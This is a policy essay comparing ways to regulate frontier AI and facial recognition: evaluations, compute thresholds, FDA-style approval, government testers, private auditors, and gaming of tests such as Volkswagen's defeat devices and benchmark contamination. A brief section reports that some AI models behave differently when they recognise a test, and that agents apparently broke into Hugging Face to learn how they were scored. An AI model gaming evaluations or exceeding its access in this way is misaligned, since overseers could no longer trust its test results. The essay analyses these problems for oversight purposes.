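Testers of face recognition software usually know what job it will do, but a frontier model can do thousands of jobs, and its performance depends on how people set it up. An evaluation records what the model did on a set of tasks with a particular prompt, some tools (such as a web browser or a program for running code) and a limited number of attempts.

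Users may get more out of a model than its testers did. If a model completes a hacking task on 5 percent of its attempts, a tester who lets it try once will probably record a failure, but a criminal who lets it try 50 times has a 92 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). For many crimes, failed attempts have almost no consequences for the criminal. Users may also write better prompts, connect better tools or, if they can download the model, train it further.

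A test score is normally a lower bound on what a model can do, but it can overstate the model's ability if the model saw the answers during training, the scoring accepts bad work, or the developer or model cheats. Still, a high score on a dangerous task is generally strong evidence that a model has the ability, while a low score is weak evidence that it doesn't. Regulators can therefore be fairly confident when they hold back a model that did well on a hacking test, but should be less confident when they clear one that did badly.

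Capability isn't the same as harm, and people can get much less out of a model than its score suggests. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

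When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who used the same models named one in less than 35 percent of cases, no better than the control group. Some users left out important details, and some ignored good suggestions. The models are old now, and newer ones may be better at getting the necessary details from users. The study still shows that a model can do well on a test and much worse in use, even with the same medical knowledge.

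Software engineering has a similar gap between test results and usable work. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an AI agent 18 tasks from real software projects. Its code passed the projects' automated tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff reviewed the code that had passed and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work.

Both studies measured ordinary, useful work, so they don't show that tests overstate danger by as much. The average user matters little to the risk of a catastrophe, and a few skilled attackers might get far more out of a model than the 1,298 members of the public did. Regulators need to know what the best-prepared users can do, which is also the hardest thing to test.

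### Evidence that would settle it

Governments could collect most of the missing evidence on facial recognition. Police have thousands of old cases in which DNA, fingerprints or other strong evidence later established who was in the picture. A laboratory could search with each original still twice, once with the right person in the gallery and once without. This would measure error rates for the photos, thresholds and gallery sizes that police actually use.

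Police would also have to report what happens after a match. Even Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias in the national system only in late November 2025, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier. Detroit's settlement includes an audit of every case since 2017 in which officers used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. If other cities did the same, they could count both wrongful arrests and total arrests, and the ACLU's list would no longer be the best available count.

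Somebody could then compare the two sets of figures. If police forces with higher-scoring software made fewer wrongful arrests per thousand searches, the case for a pass mark would be much stronger. If forces using the same software at the same threshold had very different wrongful arrest rates, lawmakers would do better to regulate how officers use a match.

The comparison is harder for frontier models, because serious incidents are rare and the tests keep changing. But developers in California, New York and Illinois must now report serious incidents to the state. For each one, investigators could check whether the model had shown the relevant ability in tests before release. If it hadn't, they could rerun the tests with the prompts and tools the people involved had used.

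## Whether regulators can run each kind of rule

Even a test that predicts harm well is useless if the agency has no staff to run it. Category rules need fewer staff, but officials still have to decide which products a rule covers and check any figures that companies report about themselves. The costs of testing, classifying products and checking figures fall on different people, and each task relies on information that different people hold.

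| Task | Who bears most of the cost | Who holds the information | How long a decision takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a product falls within a category | Whoever makes or wants a product near the edge of the definition | Usually anyone who can read the product's description | Minutes in clear cases, but possibly years if the dispute goes to court |
| Checking a number that companies report | The regulator, because reporting is cheap and verifying isn't | The company and any firm that rents it chips | Unknown, since no regulator routinely verifies compute |
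| Testing each system | The developer, which prepares the evidence, and the regulator, which employs the testers | The developer, until it hands over the system | 12 days for GPT-5.6, and about five months for a typical AI medical device |

### Deciding what a category covers

San Francisco could enforce its ban on facial recognition without a testing laboratory, because a city lawyer can usually tell from a product's description whether it identifies people by their faces. Each decision also stays useful because it applies to every similar product.

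Some products are harder to classify. Software that guesses the age of a shop's customers analyses faces but doesn't identify anyone, so San Francisco's definition probably leaves it out. A program that gathers every clip of the same unnamed stranger from a hundred cameras doesn't identify anyone either, but an officer who later learns the stranger's name has identified them in all the clips. Police and civil liberties groups would disagree about whether the definition covers this program, and a court might have to decide.

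System-by-system approval also leads to disputes over definitions, because an agency needs to know which products to test. The FDA, for example, reviews software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. An approval agency therefore has to budget for these disputes as well as for the tests.

### Checking reported compute

Product descriptions are public, but only the developer and its suppliers know how much compute went into a model. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures that companies report themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that a figure was accurate or that a company had disclosed all its training runs.

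The best check available now is still to ask the cloud providers that rent out the chips, as Heim and Koessler described. The providers' billing records show the most compute a customer could have used, but real training runs use only part of a chip's maximum speed.

Billing records can show that some developers stayed below the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but for others an official also needs to know how efficiently the chips ran, which the developer knows best. If a developer rented 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second, the most it could have done is 8.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. If it rented 20,000 chips, the maximum would be 1.7 × 10^26, and the developer would be below the threshold if the chips ran at 40 percent of full speed and just above it at 60 percent.

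Billing records also don't cover chips that a developer owns. This is a serious gap, because some of the largest developers run their own data centres. Google, for instance, is both an AI developer and a cloud provider, so its records wouldn't come from an independent party.

Ansari reviews several other methods. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing site but can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

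Chips that count their own operations would be a more direct check. Nvidia's H100 chips already have such counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software could interfere with them. Researchers cited by Ansari estimated that secure counters would take chip firms 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, regulators could rely on them between 2032 and 2034.

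Compute thresholds are still workable in the meantime. A company that lies about a training run has to trust every employee who worked on it to keep the secret, and a developer at ten times the threshold would still be over it after underreporting by 20 percent. Verification matters most for models close to the threshold and for developers who hide a run completely. It would matter much more if countries agreed to limit training by treaty, because a government that wanted to cheat could help its companies hide the evidence.

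The revenue and spending tests in American laws are easier to check, since accountants already audit most large companies' books. Officials would still have to decide which spending counts as AI spending.

### How the FDA authorises AI devices

The FDA is the best example of an agency that judges AI systems one at a time. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the agency's list by the end of June 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The agency authorised 18 AI devices in 2016, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025.

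A company can take one of three routes. Almost all use premarket notification, known as 510(k). The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. For example, a company with software that marks possible polyps during a bowel examination might compare it with an existing polyp detector. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that have no predicate and pose low to moderate risk. Premarket approval is the stricter route for high-risk devices such as pacemakers.

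The authorisation counts below come from Alshahrani. The review times come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, a study of 952 AI devices authorised up to 2024.

| Route | AI devices authorised by June 2026 | Share of total | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 96.2% | 134 days |
| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% | 349 days |

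Reviews took a little longer in 2024. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, studied the 168 devices from that year that were on the list when they collected their data. The median review took 151 days for 510(k) and 372 for De Novo. Reviews ranged from 23 to 887 days, so a company can't plan confidently around the median.

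Comparing a new device with a predicate makes review manageable. A reviewer judges whether a new polyp detector is about as good as the old one, and doesn't have to decide from scratch how many missed polyps are too many. A slow De Novo review can also make many later reviews quicker, since the new device can serve as their predicate. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants had opened categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 devices through 510(k), or about eight per grant.

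The weakness of 510(k) is that a device can only be as well proven as its predicate, the existing device it resembles. Almarie and colleagues found 159 devices that had used 510(k) in 2024 and could identify a predicate for 155 of them from public documents. Those 155 devices cited 141 different predicates, 50 of which weren't on the FDA's list of AI devices. A company can therefore sell AI software partly because it resembles a product without any AI, even though the two may make mistakes for different reasons.

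The public can't easily tell how well the devices work. Only 49 of the 168 summaries that Almarie and colleagues read gave both sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom the device detects) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the device correctly clears). As with face recognition, one figure is of little use without the other. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked at 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found that only about half the summaries reported any details of a study, and six reported a randomised trial. Both papers describe public summaries, and the FDA's reviewers may have seen much more.

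Despite these faults, the FDA is strong evidence that a regulator can approve large numbers of AI systems individually. If every review took 151 days, the 335 authorisations in 2025 would mean that the agency was reviewing about 139 successful applications on an average day. It can do this because Congress has given it legal power over manufacturers, who also pay fees towards the cost of review. It was regulating medical devices long before they contained AI.

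### Why the comparison breaks down for general-purpose models

A reviewer can work out what to test in a polyp detector from its intended use. Reviewers can collect recordings of bowel examinations, ask specialists to mark the polyps and count how many the software finds. A frontier model has no single intended use. Its developer can say it is meant for writing and programming, but a reviewer can't work out from this whether to test it for help with poisons, hacking, fraud or suicide.

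The agency has to choose which dangers to look for, and it may miss one that nobody has thought of. Even the FDA is finding this difficult. MedTech Dive notes that foundation models, large models with many uses, are a challenge for regulators now that device developers are adopting them.

Substantial equivalence also loses its meaning for chatbots. Two polyp detectors do the same job, so a reviewer can compare their misses and false alarms. A chatbot may be better than its predecessor at refusing to help with weapons but also much better at breaking into computers, and medical rules don't specify how an official should weigh one change against the other. Comparing each model with its predecessor also allows the gradual drift described earlier, in which each new model adds only a little danger.

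A third difference is who controls how the system is used. A hospital buys a polyp detector for a known purpose, and a doctor can check its suggestions. Users of a frontier model can give it new tools after testing ends, so the public can end up using a different system from the one the agency tested.

A five-month review is tolerable for a device that a manufacturer will sell for years, but Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in less time. If the government took 151 days to review each model, a developer would often have a better model ready before it could sell the previous one.

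There are far fewer frontier models than devices to review. Britain's institute tested about 15 models a year in its first two years. At 30 days each, it would have had one or two under test at a time, compared with the FDA's 139 open files. A frontier model regulator could therefore have a small staff, provided they were good enough to find dangers nobody had listed for them.

### Government testers in Washington and London

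CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was meant to supply much of this expertise in the US. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A loan from a government technology fund brought the 2026 total to about $15 million. The British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, reports £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing equipment.

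| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | $10 million a year, about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | £66 million a year |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British total | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Models tested | No public total since reports stopped in June 2026 | More than 30 by December 2025 |
| Access before release | By agreement; the June order allows the government up to 30 days | By agreement; no fixed period |
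| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |

The staff comparison comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and the British model count comes from MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Neither government appears to publish how many days its testers usually get. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of Parliament asked which companies had given the British institute early access to their latest models, and the minister replied that the government doesn't give a "running commentary" on models being tested.

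IFP, an American think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, or $26 million for a minimal version. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, but officials wrote that request before Anthropic released Mythos. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000. At that rate, CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 people if it bought no computing power and hired no outside experts.

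Congress has moved slowly on funding for CAISI. Representative Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need, FedScoop reported. The bill he sought to amend allows $20 million.

More money might not be enough. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's export controls took it offline, and that the tests had little influence on the decision. Neither the government nor the companies have to follow CAISI's advice. The administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6's safety testing and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list weaknesses that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, so this is only suggestive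 evidence about the quality of its work.

The NSA, which runs the classified hacking benchmarks, has far greater resources than CAISI, but outsiders can't tell how many of its staff work on AI models. The government can also get tests from companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemistry risks by Scale, which sells training data to AI developers. Buying a test this way is quicker than hiring chemists, but the government then relies on a firm that sells to some of the companies it regulates.

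Britain's institute, by contrast, has money and experts but depends on American companies for models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Within the previous month, Anthropic had already declined to submit another model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British law could require tests before a model goes on sale in the UK, but the US government could still stop a company from handing it over for testing.

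Testers also need some independence from politicians. ABC News found that officials have asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, and the centre has had no permanent director for months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Some observers hope being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and money. Others fear officials will soften findings that embarrass the industry. The FDA's staff face political pressure too, but they work under a detailed law, and the agency publishes a summary of most devices it clears.

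### Auditors whom developers pay

If governments can't hire enough testers, private firms could do some of the checking, which is the role that the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts give to independent verification organisations. The developer would pay for the audit, while the government would write the rules, license the auditor and be able to revoke the licence.

Illinois has adopted a simpler version. Its law lets large frontier developers choose their own yearly auditor and sets only general requirements. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". Accountants have had decades to agree on what such phrases mean for company accounts, but nobody has yet settled what they mean for frontier AI.

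Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects this to produce lenient auditors. Suppose one firm spends three months on an audit and lists twenty failures, while another spends three weeks and lists two. A developer that wants an easy audit will hire the second. The strict firm loses business until it becomes more lenient or leaves the market. The main deterrent to leniency is the risk of a lawsuit after a disaster, which may seem remote to an auditor who wants to keep a client.

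Bullock thinks the Illinois provisions are well designed but that the state has limited capacity to run a complex programme for companies based elsewhere. The law gives officials no explicit power to write more detailed rules. Even a strict auditor can check a company only against the company's own safety framework, and Bullock describes the one xAI published to comply with California's law as bare and general.

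The strongest reply to Bullock is that some developers will want a strict auditor. A company that sells to banks or hospitals may gain more from an audit its customers trust than from one that is easy to pass. This incentive could work for ordinary reliability, because customers suffer when a product fails. The argument is less convincing for catastrophic risks, because most victims wouldn't be customers.

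The June draft of the federal bill included the remedies Bullock favours. It would have let the Commerce Department license auditors, revoke their licences, set minimum requirements for audits and restrict conflicts of interest. It also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have run the system. The draft didn't say clearly what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safety measures inadequate, so the developer might have been able to ignore even a strict auditor's findings.

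In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for standard contracts that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, a waiting period before people move between auditing firms and the developers they audit, and other ways of paying auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund from which a regulator hires and assigns the auditors, so that auditors wouldn't lose clients by writing strict reports.

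Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. They modelled it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Such a body would have to re-examine enough audits to make leniency unprofitable. Suppose a lenient audit lets a firm keep a client worth $2 million, and losing its accreditation would cost the firm $20 million. If inspectors recognise every lenient audit they re-examine, they would have to re-examine more than one audit in ten, or more than one in five if they recognise only half.

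Re-examining an audit takes people who could have done it themselves, so private auditors reduce the number of testers the government needs, but it still needs some. A licensing office without technical staff would have to judge auditors by their paperwork. This is a good reason to fund CAISI properly even if Congress leaves most of the checking to private firms.

Honest auditors also have technical limits. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but they consider the top two levels impossible for now. At the lowest, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Conflict-of-interest rules can't fix this, because even an impartial auditor may not see a training run that the company has hidden.

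### Publishing review times and audit errors

Almarie and colleagues could calculate the FDA's review times because the agency publishes the dates on which it receives and decides each application. The US government could publish the same two dates for every frontier model without revealing any test questions. Supporters of approval would have a strong case if waits stayed under a month when several developers applied at once. If waits reached five months, MONITOR's rule that a developer must wait for an answer would look much more burdensome than SAFE's, which allows a model's release unless an official acts.

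The most useful figure on private audits is how many serious problems auditors miss. Government testers could repeat some of the first Illinois audits, with the developers' permission or under a new law, and publish the number of serious failures that the original auditors didn't report. They should also record whether developers rehire auditors who report many failures as often as those who report few. If developers kept dropping the stricter auditors, that would be direct evidence for Bullock's prediction.

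The first results would be weak evidence because few companies are large frontier developers. If testers repeated ten audits and found no serious misses, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as about one in four. Testers could learn faster by planting known faults, as airport security inspectors do when they send fake weapons through scanners. A developer could agree to leave a few false entries in its safety records, and the regulator would count how many the auditor found.

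Regulators need figures on category rules as well. California, New York and Illinois could each pick a few developers that report compute just below the threshold, ask their cloud providers for the billing records, and publish how often the records did not match the reported compute. They could also publish how many companies disputed whether a law covered them and how long each dispute took to settle.

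## How each kind of rule is gamed

Even a regulator with enough money and staff has to deal with companies that try to get around its rules. Approval by test results gives companies a reason to score well, and there may be cheaper ways to do that than making a better product. A rule that covers a whole category of AI gives them a reason to keep their products outside that category.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a company gaming a test. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* summarises their longer study *The Law of the Test*, which examined a similar American scandal over truck engines. They argue that officials who remembered the truck scandal could have foreseen the Volkswagen one.

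### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that helps form smog, a new car may emit. It certified the diesel Volkswagen Jetta to a limit of 0.07 grams a mile. The limit for diesel cars had been 1.25 grams from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, although other rule changes make the two limits hard to compare exactly.

Cutting a diesel engine's nitrogen oxide emissions tends to increase soot, and tuning the engine to save fuel increases nitrogen oxide. Volkswagen avoided this trade-off with software that detected when a car was undergoing an official test and turned on the full emissions controls only then. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, or 2.8 grams a mile, which is more than twice the earlier limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 of these cars in the United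 States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, found the problem by measuring emissions on the road. For its study *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on set routes in California. They drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, and tested two of the three in a state laboratory.

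Two of the three cars were Volkswagens, and they exceeded the limit by 15 to 40 times in highway driving, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*. The researchers gave regulators the results in 2014. Volkswagen disputed them, then carried out a voluntary recall that didn't fix the problem. The EPA formally accused the company in September 2015.

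EPA's own checks had missed the software for years. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress, explains that manufacturers had to test cars again after production and EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year at its own laboratory. European regulators relied more on government tests before sale, and they missed it too. Government testing didn't help because the software could recognise the standard test whoever ran it. The third car in the study, a BMW, met its emissions targets, which suggests that Volkswagen could have complied.

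A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA announced that it would start screening cars for "defeat devices", parts or software that switch off emissions controls. Europe added a road test, which has applied to all new passenger cars since 2019. ICCT's *Ten Years After Dieselgate* reports that some diesel vehicles certified to the strictest standards still emit two to four times the limit. That is far below 40 times, but the comparison is rough because the vehicles and limits differ.

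### When designing for the test is cheating

Volkswagen's software was plainly illegal, but the truck engines of the 1990s are harder to judge. Coglianese's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a laboratory test that measured emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but after some time on the open road, their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix for better performance. Coglianese and Nash estimate the extra pollution at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides.

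The manufacturers denied installing defeat devices but settled in 1998 for $83 million. The book *Regulation by Litigation* argued that EPA had sued to get pollution cuts it couldn't get by writing a rule. *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms* replied that EPA was trying to enforce existing law, as it appeared to be.

Companies can also cause harm by designing for a test, even when they don't intend to cheat. American manufacturers built early airbags to protect crash-test dummies the size of an average man, and some of those airbags killed children and small adults in minor accidents. Regulators responded by requiring tests with dummies of several sizes.

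AI developers face a similar ambiguity. A developer that trains a chatbot to refuse the kinds of request on a safety test is doing what the regulator wants, provided the chatbot also refuses similar requests that weren't on the test. If it refuses only the tested ones, the developer has gamed the test, perhaps without meaning to. A regulator can tell the difference by giving the chatbot new requests, without proving what the developer intended.

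### Is the tested face recognition software the software on sale?

A company doesn't have to send NIST the face recognition software it sells. Under the January 2021 version of NIST's entry agreement, an entry "need not be used in a production system or be commercially available". It only has to be a stable program that follows the test plan. This makes sense for a scientific evaluation that universities also enter, but a law like Virginia's uses the result to approve a commercial product. A company could enter an accurate but slow prototype and sell police a faster, less accurate program.

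NIST does much more to stop companies from tuning their software to the test. It keeps its photographs private, and *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes its other precautions. NIST gives out no training images, and the software may not learn from the photographs it processes during the test or contact a server. If the software tries to contact a server, NIST will stop all tests for the organisation that submitted it and delete that organisation's test reports.

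Developers still learn from each published score whether their latest change helped. Without the four-month wait between entries, a company could keep each change that raised its score and gradually fit its software to photographs it had never seen.

A police force can ask the vendor for the exact name of the tested version, look it up in NIST's archived reports and write it into the contract. The force still has to take the vendor's word that the delivered software is the same.

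A better check could follow NIST's own procedure. Before testing an entry, NIST runs it on a few validation images and compares the results with those from the developer's computers. Usually the templates and scores match exactly. An inspector could run the tested version and a police force's copy on the same photographs and compare the scores. The scores might differ slightly between computers, but large differences would be good evidence that the vendor had delivered something other than the tested version.

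NIST can't offer this check now because it promises to use entries only for its own test and not to share them without the developer's written permission. Legislators could easily fix this by making that permission a condition of approval.

### Training on the test questions

If the text a language model learns from includes a test's questions and answers, the model may do well on the test by recalling them. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident, because people post tests online and developers collect text from the internet.

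Training on similar questions can also raise a model's score a great deal. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They tested models on ArenaHard, a set of questions from the same source. A model trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of its comparisons, while one trained on a mix with 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent.

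Some of that gain may be a real improvement in answering the kinds of questions Arena users ask. But a regulator who used the score to measure general ability would mistake the more than doubled win rate for a general improvement, when it came mainly from training for one type of test.

The site also gave some companies more data to practise on than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. LMArena disputed the figures for other developers. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the share of open models at 40.9 percent, compared with 8.8 percent in the study. Most of this difference comes from definitions, because the 8.8 percent covers only fully open-source models. Adding the study's 29.7 percent for open-weight models brings its total to 38.5 percent.

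### Choosing the best of 27 versions

A company can also mislead people with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the Arena in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models. A few favoured developers could do this and publish only their best result.

Luck alone makes the best of many scores too high. Suppose 27 versions of a model are equally good, and random variation in the voting gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the standard deviation were 50 points, it would be about 100 points too high.

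The two sides disagree about how large this effect is. In an early version of the study, a simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from testing 20 versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that appears to come from the Arena's organisers, argues that this result depends entirely on how much random variation the researchers assumed. It reports a simulation with 50 identical versions that showed an effect about a tenth as large.

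That is a good reply about luck, but real versions aren't identical. By testing 27 different ones, a company can find the one that voters like most. This misleads people only if the company then releases a different version, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard matched the one customers could use. The organisers replied that they rank only the final public model, The Decoder reported. But in April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, apparently with a version tuned for conversation that differed from the one Meta had released.

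Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and they disclosed this. In their reply, the organisers disputed the size of the advantage more than the existence of private testing.

NIST's rules for face recognition prevent most of this, because a developer can't withdraw once NIST has received its software. At the pace NIST allows, Meta would have needed more than eight years to test 27 versions.

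### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. This resembles the Volkswagen case, except that no engineer has to have planned it. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same behaviour in ordinary use.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

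### Staying outside a category

Companies can avoid a category rule by changing what they sell or how they describe it. American truck makers, for example, sold "gliders", new truck bodies with older engines. In 2016 EPA had to specify that gliders counted as new vehicles, and it let small manufacturers keep making a limited number in 2017 without meeting the new requirements. Some buyers may have just wanted a cheap truck, so not every glider was necessarily an attempt to evade the rules, but any exemption for old engines made gliders more attractive.

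Most AI category rules are too recent to have a comparable record of gaming. The incentive is clearest where a rule depends on a product's purpose, because the company writes the description. A firm could sell software as an administrative aid even if it effectively decides which job applicants an employer sees. In the EU, the provider also makes the first judgment about whether its system qualifies for an exemption under Article 6(3), though it has to register the system.

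A company can also avoid rules that apply above a numerical threshold. A developer might train a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold. This is legal, and legislators who dislike the result should move the threshold. But a developer might also train a large model and lie about how much compute it used, and officials who see only the reported figure can't tell which has happened.

A regulator that relies on a company's own data can be misled. The US government alleged that the truck maker Hino regularly altered the emission test data it submitted for over a decade, affecting about 105,000 truck engines from model years 2010 to 2019 (EPA, 2026). AI regulators also rely on companies' own figures for compute.

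Companies try harder to escape a category when the rules for it are stricter. Few would redesign a product to avoid filing a report, but many more would do so to avoid a ban. Escaping a category is less likely to mislead customers than cheating on a test, because the product gets no certificate suggesting that an official has checked it. When Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, its customers were told that their cars met the limit.

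### Matching remedies to rules

Governments have four main remedies for gaming: keeping tests secret and changing them, checking products already in use, requiring companies to prove what they claim, and punishing cheating. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, advises officials to compare tests with the alternatives by looking at how they would enforce each one.

| Remedy | Rule it suits best | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
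|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, changing tests | System-by-system approval | Training on the questions | A company that sells a different version |
| Checks on products in use | System-by-system approval, and categories based on purpose | Different behaviour in tests, swapped versions and false descriptions | Models that a company uses only internally |
| Duties on the company | Both, especially compute thresholds and exemptions | Hidden results and unsupported claims | Well-made false records |
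| Penalties | Both | Deliberate cheating | Cheating that nobody finds |

Secret tests have worked well for systems that analyse photographs of faces, and NIST has begun to offer a similar, voluntary programme for general AI models. The Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation tests models on data their developers can't train on. Its first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme measures useful skills more than dangers.

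Changing a test makes it harder to compare scores from different years. The tester can solve this by running some older products on the new test, as NIST does when it runs each developer's two most recent algorithms on its current tests.

To find out whether secrecy matters, testers could write new questions as difficult as some published ones and give models both sets. If a model scores 90 percent on the published questions and 70 percent on the new ones, while models trained before publication do equally well on both, the model was probably trained on the published questions. If every model scores the same on both sets, secrecy may not be worth the loss of public scrutiny.

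EPA was already testing cars after sale, but it used a laboratory procedure that Volkswagen's software could recognise. Tests under other conditions would have caught the company sooner. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* lets the agency test cars in any conditions that drivers may reasonably be expected to meet. An AI regulator could also test systems as they are normally used, by using a chatbot through an ordinary customer account or running searches on a police force's copy of its face recognition software.

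The number of checks matters too. If a regulator examines a random 5 percent of approved products each year, a product on sale for seven years has about a 30 percent chance of being checked at least once (1 − 0.95^7). Outside researchers can add checks, as they did with Volkswagen, because anybody can hire a car and drive it, but very few people can run a police force's face search system. Washington State's requirement that vendors let outsiders test their software therefore looks more valuable as a source of extra checks than as a substitute for an official test.

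These checks would show whether companies were gaming the main test. If products regularly did worse in use than in official tests on the same kinds of material, regulators would need to change the test. If the results matched for several years, regulators could safely make fewer checks.

Duties on companies work best when the company holds the relevant information. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a heavy-duty vehicle manufacturer whose design is under investigation must show to EPA's satisfaction that the design contains no defeat device. An AI law could similarly require a company claiming an exemption to prove that its product qualifies, or require a developer to certify that it sells the version officials tested. Singh and colleagues propose that developers never be allowed to withdraw a score, and suggest a limit of three private versions at a time.

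Developers could not reasonably be required to prove that a model never behaves differently in tests, since nobody knows how to prove it. They could still be required to report any such behaviour they find. Regulators could judge whether these duties work by comparing a random sample of company statements with inspectors' findings. A falling rate of false statements would be good evidence that they do.

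A fine deters cheating only if its size, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what the company would gain. California's highest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A developer that expected to make $10 million by hiding a serious incident would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught, unless it also lost customers. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their revenue, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. If the chance of being caught were one in ten, a fine of that size would deter cheating worth up to $60 million.

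Volkswagen eventually paid more than $34 billion in fines, penalties and settlements, according to ICCT. But the allegations against Hino cover engines up to model year 2019, two years after Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty. EPA had also accused Volkswagen of using defeat devices in 1973. These cases suggest that a large fine for one company isn't enough to make others honest. They don't show that penalties are useless, because nobody can count the companies that decided not to cheat.

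To measure deterrence, governments would need to check the same number of randomly chosen products in the same way every year and see whether the share of cheats fell after fines went up. They can't just count the cheats they catch, because that number also falls when inspectors stop looking.

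## How fast certificates and category definitions go out of date

Rules go out of date even when every company is honest. An approved system changes, so the approval describes software that people no longer use. Products improve until nearly all of them pass the test. Or a definition no longer singles out the products lawmakers had in mind, for example when ordinary models start using an amount of training compute that only the best models once needed.

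### Approvals for old versions

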